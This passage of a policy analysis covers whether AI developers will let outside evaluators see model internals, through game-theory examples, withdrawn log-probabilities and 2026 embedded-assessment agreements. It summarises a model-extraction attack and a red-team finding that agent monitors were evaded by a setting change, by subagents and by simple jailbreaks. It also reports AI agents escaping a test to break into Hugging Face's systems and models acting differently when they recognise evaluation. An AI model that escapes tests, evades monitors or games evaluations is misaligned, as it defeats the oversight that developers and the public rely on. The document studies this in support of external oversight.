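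There is a reasonable argument for giving auditors only query access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum an auditor needs. Queries show how the system will actually behave, work the same way on any model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. Stopping at queries is convenient for developers because they already sell query access.

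Finding a fault can also hurt the developer. Casper and colleagues expect deeper audits to make a company more credible, but they note that it might fear evidence of weak performance, security holes or careless management, which could damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. The value of the findings to the developer depends partly on who hears about them first. A private report before a model's release could save the company from an expensive mistake, while the same report in a newspaper a month after release could drive customers away.

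### What opening might cost

The drawbacks that matter most to a developer's decision are lost secrets, easier imitation by rivals, demands on staff time and slower service to customers. A standard would help with some of these much more than others.

An evaluator with access to internals may learn how a model is built, and Charnock and colleagues add that one who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a bigger danger, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. They suggest confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those in financial auditing. Those measures suit a few named auditors better than hundreds of academics. The RUSI taskforce also rated the risk of theft from read access to internals as high, though mainly because its category included the weights.

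Rivals can already imitate a model by training a cheaper one on its replies, which is called distillation. Activations would give an imitator more information per reply than text does. It is unclear how much that would help, but it probably depends on how many activations the developer releases.

Providing access also takes staff time, which is a more ordinary problem and the one a standard would reduce most. Charnock and colleagues add that longer evaluations need more supervision and can delay a release.

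Slower service may be the easiest cost to avoid. Adding activation hooks to the servers that handle customers' requests could slow every reply. A developer could instead keep a separate copy of the model for research. If that copy needed 64 chips at an invented price of $3 an hour each, it would cost

64 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.7 million a year

A company that sells access to a frontier model could afford that cost, though the real figure might be several times higher. When chips are scarce, the company also loses the revenue those chips would have earned. Serving costs still seem unlikely to be the main reason for refusing to open a model's internals. The risks of losing secrets and being imitated are more plausible reasons, and a shared format alone wouldn't remove them.

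### How suppliers withdrew log-probabilities

OpenAI and Google have both sold ordinary customers log-probabilities, which show how likely a token was according to the probabilities the model assigned. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment, although log-probabilities reveal much less than activations do.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that customers could use this kind of access to extract part of a commercial model. For under $20, the researchers recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token. They also learned each model's width (the number of values it keeps for each token), which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

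The team had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. It also worked out the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked the team not to publish. The team estimated that extracting that model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries, but didn't do it.

The attack revealed only a small part of each model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers before it. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack was about ten times cheaper for customers who could both see log-probabilities and adjust the scores of chosen tokens, so one possible defence was to stop them from doing both at once. Every defence the researchers considered had a drawback, such as lost functionality or extra work for the supplier.

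An interface that returned raw activations would reveal a model's width, because a researcher could count the numbers. But many experiments don't need the full list. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and compressed them to 256 numbers before giving them to their probes. A developer's server could do the same, using one fixed method of compression, and return only the 256 numbers. This would hide the width and still support the kind of lie detection they tested, although the compressed numbers might reveal other things.

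Some restrictions loosened after 2024. In July 2025 Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way for customers to see why a model chose one word over another. In one of its examples, the model labels a lukewarm restaurant review "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, or about 98 percent confidence. A business could accept confident labels like this one and have a person review the doubtful ones.

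Google later stopped returning log-probabilities for its newer models. A customer asked on the company's developer forum why requests that had worked until that day were failing (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug or a deliberate decision, and was told that the system was working as intended and that log-probabilities were "no longer returned for 3.X models".

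OpenAI restricts access to log-probabilities when a model reasons before it answers. Its *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and programmers can't turn reasoning off in two of the models it covers.

| Models in 2026 | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available, because reasoning is always on |
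| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Not available while reasoning is on |
| Google's Gemini 3 series | Not available |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 series | Users' reports conflict |
| Claude, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible endpoint | Not available; Anthropic leaves the field empty |

The 2024 attack does not fully explain these restrictions. Google launched its log-probability feature more than a year after the attack became public, so it evidently thought then that it could offer the feature safely. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the forum reply gives a reason for the current restrictions. The companies may want to make distillation harder. Log-probabilities may also be less informative when a model has already reached its answer in hidden reasoning.

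Still, the episode suggests that developers expect to lose by giving such access. Suppliers withdrew log-probabilities even though paying customers used them, and some of those customers asked for them back. Demand for activations is smaller, and the information is more sensitive. However, any customer could request log-probabilities, whereas a developer could restrict activations to approved researchers under contract. OpenAI agreed to let Carlini's team attack its models on those terms.

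### The argument for equal access

Some safety researchers want outsiders to have roughly the same access to the best models as a developer's own employees. A mid-2026 essay, *Model access for third-parties*, calls this "model access parity". It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It argues that as AI speeds up research, even a short lag could leave outsiders working far more slowly than insiders, and no amount of philanthropic funding would buy them the same speed.

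The essay is mainly about using models to do research. One commenter distinguished this from studying the models themselves, which calls for fine-tuning, access to internals and control over the start of a model's reply. The commenter considered the two kinds of access about equally important. A developer could grant one without the other, for example by giving an evaluator early use of a new model through the ordinary API.

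Most of the essay's argument concerns benefits to society, and a developer could accept all of it and still refuse to open its models' internals. The same commenter offered a better reason for a company to change its mind. As models become more dangerous, companies will want to rely less on trusting their staff, so they will have to build interfaces that leak little even if an attacker gets into an employee's account. Once those interfaces exist, letting in outsiders becomes much easier. The commenter thought a company could do so without much extra risk if there were only a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access.

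Developers have given few public reasons for refusing access to activations, so their position has to be inferred from what they have written about related secrets. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size and design because of "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models" (quoted by Carlini and colleagues). In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

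The competitive reason concerns a loss to the developer itself, and equal access for outsiders wouldn't remove that loss. The safety reason is harder to judge, because more information makes a model easier to attack but also helps people trying to find its faults before attackers do. A developer that relies on the safety reason should be more willing to give approved researchers access than to publish details to everyone.

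The commenters also discussed a smaller drawback, that granting access to one group encourages others to ask. One thought this was a good enough reason for METR to keep quiet about any special access it had. Others objected that a company can easily refuse a request, and that evaluators shouldn't make the companies' arguments for them. Published criteria for access would reduce this problem, since a company could point to them when it said no.

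### What would settle it

A pilot at one developer could replace most of the guesses with measurements. The developer would set aside a copy of a current model and give a few outside teams an interface for reading and changing its activations.

To measure leakage in a pilot, a developer could first pay a separate team to reconstruct as much of the model as possible through the interface, with a fixed number of requests. The developer knows the true weights and design, so it could score the attempt exactly, as OpenAI did when it confirmed the widths that Carlini's team had found. It could also record how many staff hours the pilot took and how much the interface slowed the model.

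A fair test of the benefits would have two outside teams look for faults with the same time, data and computing power, but let only one team see the internals. Before they started, the developer would give a sealed list of the faults it already knew about to someone that it and the teams trusted. Any serious fault the teams found that wasn't on the list would count as a gain, and the difference between the teams' results would show how much of that gain came from access to the internals.

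The results would fall into one of three ranges. In the invented example, a developer whose costs turned out to be below 3 would gain by opening alone. Between 3 and 6, it would gain only if enough of its rivals opened too. Above 6, it would lose even if all of them did, and only a penalty or a cheaper design would make opening worthwhile.

A pilot would miss some of the developer's losses, because rivals might take a year or more to use what leaked, and a lawsuit over a published fault could take longer. The developer would also have some control over what the public learned. Goyal and colleagues report that when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their seven questions were agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact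 anything that wasn't already public. A pilot on similar terms would persuade few people who doubted the developer.

Developers could reveal something about their costs even without a pilot. Each could sign a promise to open its model's internals on a set date, binding only if the other three also signed. This would prevent free-riding, because no company could stay closed while the other three opened. At a cost of 5, signing is safe, because a developer gains 1 if everyone signs and loses nothing if someone doesn't. At a cost of 7, a developer would refuse to sign. If a company said it was only waiting for its rivals but refused to sign, it would be hard to believe.

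## Which developer would have to move first

Without a joint promise of that kind, one developer has to open its models before it knows what the others will do. Farrell and Saloner studied this problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), where they asked whether an industry can stay stuck with an old technology when every firm would be better off if they all switched to a new one.

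If the firms know each other's preferences, they don't get stuck. The last firm will switch once the others have. The second-to-last firm can predict this, so it switches too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm. When some firms are keener than others, the keenest goes first and the rest follow.

Uncertainty can prevent firms from switching together. Farrell and Saloner also modelled two firms that each know their own preference but not the other's. A very keen firm switches straight away, while a mildly keen one waits and switches only if the other does. Two mildly keen firms therefore wait for each other and neither switches, although both would have gained if they had. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". Talking beforehand removes it when both firms want the change, but can make it worse when only one does.

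### A chain of four developers

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four developers, A to D, expect findings worth 6, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 from opening their models' internals. A developer that opens loses 5 and gains 1 for every developer that has already opened.

| Developer | Value of its own findings | Gain from earlier adopters | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
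| B | 4.5 | 1 | 5 | +0.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | +0.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | +0.5 |

Developer A opens access to its models' internals because it gains even if no other developer does the same. Its move makes opening worthwhile for B, and then for C and D, although all three would have lost by going first.

If A's value falls to 4.5, A would lose 0.5 by going first, as B already would. C and D would lose more, so all four stay closed. The only change for B, C and D is that A no longer goes first.

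A might still start if it looked ahead. Once the others opened, their researchers' tools would help A as well, and with all four open A would earn 4.5 + 3 − 5 = 2.5. A developer that knew the others would follow would therefore go first, as in Farrell and Saloner's model with full information. But A can't be sure. Suppose it thinks that all three will follow with probability *q*, and that otherwise none will. Opening is then worth

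2.5*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*)

which is positive when *q* is above 1/6. That doesn't take much confidence. The trouble is that B is in exactly the same position, and if B goes first, A can earn the same 2.5 without the risk of ending up alone. Both have a reason to wait.

The example leaves out free-riding, which would weaken every step in the chain. It also holds the values fixed, but a serious incident can quickly make outside help more valuable. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI temporarily slowed its model development and, as GovAI reports, acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such an incident could raise a developer's value from 4.5 to above 5 and start the chain.

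### The pledges of September 2026

Evaluators worked inside AI companies before anyone made a public pledge. In March 2026, the evaluator METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the software that monitors the company's internal agents. GovAI calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

METR found that changing a single setting could disguise where an agent's traffic came from, so the monitors would probably miss it. The monitors also missed requests from subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. Simple jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a safeguard, reliably got past the monitors. Anthropic learned this while no rival was offering similar access, so hosting an evaluator seems to have been worthwhile for a developer acting alone, as it is for A at a value of 6. But because METR was testing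 monitoring software, Anthropic risked less than it would have by exposing a model's activations.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared somewhat more that spring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each company approved what METR could disclose about it.

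In September Amodei went further and said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to GovAI, he promised them ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. In response, Altman pledged employee-like access at OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

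This looks like the chain, with the keenest developer going first and the next following within days, but alarm over the Hugging Face attack may have prompted both companies. Altman made his pledge after details of the attack had alarmed the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Making a pledge is also much easier than giving anyone access.

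In Farrell and Saloner's terms, the pledges were the communication that comes before a move. Each company learned that the other was willing to host evaluators, but not whether it would show them activations. The term "employee-level" doesn't settle this, because an alignment researcher may look at activations every day while someone who reviews agents' permissions may never do so. GovAI recommends matching evaluators' access to that of staff who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers. For alignment evaluations, its examples include white-box access to intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

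### What OpenAI's assessors may see

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work as an independent evaluation of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The agreements differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it may see | Activations |
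|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform | Apparently included |
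| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records | Not mentioned |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents | Not mentioned |

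Access that isn't mentioned may still be allowed, because Transluce can ask for more as the pilot goes on. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If it asks for activations, outsiders should learn whether OpenAI agreed, which would be better evidence of OpenAI's attitude than anything public today.

Apollo and METR will examine models before training is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. GovAI cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of reasoning that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent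 during one stage of training. An interface that gave access only to the internals of released models would miss much of what these evaluators want to examine.

Goodfire is the only assessor that OpenAI describes as studying internals, and also the least like an independent auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

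The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations between OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, and Goodfire over the summer, as OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition offer. This fits the idea that an incident can make opening access to model internals more valuable to a developer. But OpenAI responded by seeking help from a supplier, and even considered owning it, which is far from giving access to researchers it doesn't choose.

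### Why critics say the terms fall short of the pledge

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be able to talk to employees. Even for those two, OpenAI keeps a list of approved staff. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, which might reveal what employees worry about privately.

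Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The placements are also short. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and Apollo is sending six people for four months. GovAI, by contrast, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

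Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for choosing good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He finds it telling that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

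The critics are right about the gap, but they complain mostly about staff and messages. OpenAI could resolve all of these complaints without letting an assessor read any activations.

### Who controls what gets published

A developer can reduce the risk of going first by controlling what evaluators publish. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September 2026 included time to fix reported problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

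The November agreements give evaluators more freedom. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe the limits of an evaluator's own work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

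Transluce has editorial control of its report and isn't taking payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs. OpenAI can redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because internal models carried out the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to people outside the company's management, on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

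These controls help explain why a company might let outsiders in at all. GovAI warns that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part. For example, in November METR published an assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and NPR reports that it led to concern in the field and calls for new regulation. A rival that had let nobody in would not have faced such a report, even if its own research was moving just as fast.

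In the chain example, control over publication reduces the developer's loss from opening to below 5, perhaps by enough to get a reluctant developer started. It also makes the findings less useful to outsiders, and a developer that can suppress too much won't gain the credibility it hoped for. Apollo's terms look like a reasonable compromise for a pilot. The ban on reporting about internal models is harder to defend, since outsiders have no other way to check those models.

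### Could embedded evaluators make a shared interface unnecessary?

An evaluator working on site at OpenAI can use the company's own tools, and the company may consider this safer than answering requests over the internet. GovAI considers stolen credentials especially dangerous when remote evaluators can access a model's internals. On site, a company can supply the laptops, restrict what leaves the building and monitor how evaluators use its systems.

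Much of what embedded evaluators look for is also specific to one company. METR described the monitoring flaw at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A shared interface for requesting activations wouldn't have helped find it.

The case for in-house tools gets stronger as placements get longer. Suppose a team needs two weeks to learn a developer's tools. That is a third of Transluce's six-week pilot, but only about 12 percent of Apollo's four months and 4 percent of a year. If developers adopted continuous assessments, as GovAI recommends, evaluators would lose one of their main reasons for wanting a shared interface.

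Evaluators would still struggle to compare models from different companies. If Apollo trained a lie-detection probe with OpenAI's tools and a similar one with Anthropic's, a difference in the scores might come from the models or from the tools. A second team couldn't easily rerun the test either. GovAI notes that few organisations are qualified to do this work, so the same evaluators are likely to work with several developers and face these problems repeatedly.

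### Could Goodfire carry one platform between developers?

The agreement with Goodfire could lead to a different outcome, in which a shared interface emerges as a by-product of one supplier's business. Goodfire is bringing its own platform to OpenAI. If it later used the same platform at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each developer would connect its models to Goodfire's software, and Goodfire would handle the differences between them. Tink played a similar role in European banking.

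Goodfire has already worked with another developer. Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models along with the data and code behind them, says Goodfire used Ai2's training pipeline to predict changes in a model's behaviour before a full training run. Goodfire also traced a decline in safety to individual training examples. This experience is useful, but everything at Ai2 was already open, and tracing the effects of training data is different from giving outsiders a standard way to read activations.

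Goodfire's independence would matter a great deal, because a developer may hesitate to connect its most secret systems to software that a rival partly owns or might acquire. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, and OpenAI tried to buy the company. Xerox and Anthropic dealt with a milder version of this worry by handing their specifications to neutral organisations, but Goodfire sells its platform, so it has no obvious commercial reason to do the same.

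Even if several developers signed up, Goodfire's customers would decide who could use the connection. A university group would need permission from the developer and probably a contract with Goodfire. Goodfire would have to publish the request format so that other people's tools could use it before the platform could become a fully shared interface. If a second closed developer adopted the platform, that would be good evidence that the technical side works. So far, OpenAI is the only closed frontier developer known to have agreed to it.

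### Weighing the candidates

Only a company with a closed frontier model can permit access to the model's internals, but anyone with enough expertise can write the specification for that access, so a different organisation could take the first step on each.

| Candidate | What would show that it had permitted access first | What would show that it had published a specification first |
|---|---|---|
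| Anthropic | An embedded team reports results from a current Claude model's activations | Anthropic publishes the request format behind its in-house tools |
| OpenAI | Apollo, METR or Transluce obtains activations, or Goodfire publishes results on a released model's internals | OpenAI adds requests for activations to Open Responses |
| Google DeepMind | An outside team trains probes on a current Gemini model | Google releases one format that works on both Gemma and Gemini |
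| Open-weight developers | Nothing, because anyone with the weights already has access | Several developers publish common layer names and tests with their models |
| Hosts and inference-server projects | A host exposes a closed model's activations with its developer's consent | vLLM or NDIF releases a stable specification with conformance tests |

**Anthropic** has made the broadest commitment. Amodei promised ongoing access whatever rivals did, which is how developer A behaves in the chain. The company has also run a successful pilot, and it learned what publishing first involves from the Model Context Protocol. Its staff gained some experience with the engineering by building Garçon to inspect large models remotely. But Anthropic's own researchers already study its models' internals closely, so outsiders might add less there than elsewhere. The embedded team may also never need to see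 activations if its permissions match those of staff who review monitoring and security.

**OpenAI** may already have moved first in a narrow sense, since its agreement lets people from another company analyse its models' internals. The agreement won't mean much to other researchers unless OpenAI extends it to an assessor that works mainly for the public. OpenAI is well placed to publish a specification, because rivals have copied its formats twice. It has also released datasets and code for testing how well a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, partly so that other developers could report results on the same tests. But OpenAI has withdrawn log-probabilities from its reasoning models, and a company that no longer offers those is unlikely to offer internals to many people.

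**Google DeepMind** has an unusual technical advantage. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps those of Gemini closed, so it could let everyone test an interface on Gemma and then offer approved researchers the same one on Gemini. OpenAI could do something similar with its GPT OSS models, but Google has a longer series of open models. Google also gave METR access to its best internal models and funded the RUSI taskforce. It has said less publicly about embedded evaluators, and Demis Hassabis isn't among the chief executives whose support GovAI describes, although that list isn't meant to be complete. Google adopted the chat completions format 20 months after its launch and supported MCP after OpenAI did. Google looks more like B or C than A.

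**Open-weight developers** already allow access to their models' internals, but they can still affect the chain. If research on open-weight models produces tools that also work on closed ones, those models count as earlier adopters. Suppose they are together worth 1 to a closed developer that values its own findings at 4.5. It would gain 4.5 + 1 − 5 = 0.5 by opening, and the chain would start. However, researchers have had tools for open-weight models for years, and closed developers haven't followed. Either the tools add less than 1, or the keenest closed developer values its own findings at less than 4, or its cost is higher than 5. Common layer names would make the tools more useful, but probably not by enough to make up a large shortfall.

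**Hosts and inference-server projects** can't open other developers' models. A cloud company that runs Claude or GPT-6 under contract would presumably need the developer's consent before exposing activations. But these projects risk the least by publishing a specification. vLLM already runs models from many developers, has a commercial reason to read activations, and has several competing add-ons whose designers could agree on a common core. NDIF has the research users and wants to set a standard, but it reaches fewer models. Neither has a secret architecture to protect, so neither would be tempted to leave out the most useful operations.

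vLLM, NDIF or the people who write tools for them are therefore most likely to write a specification, while Anthropic or OpenAI is most likely to grant permission. Anthropic has promised more, but OpenAI has signed the only public agreement that covers internals. The next reports from Apollo and Transluce could change this assessment, especially if either organization gets to examine activations or explains why it couldn't.

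For a shared interface to model internals to spread, a closed developer would have to accept a format it didn't write. The large developers did this with chat completions and MCP because customers wanted it. For activations, a handful of evaluators would be asking instead, so their request would carry more weight if they all asked for the same format before signing their next agreements.
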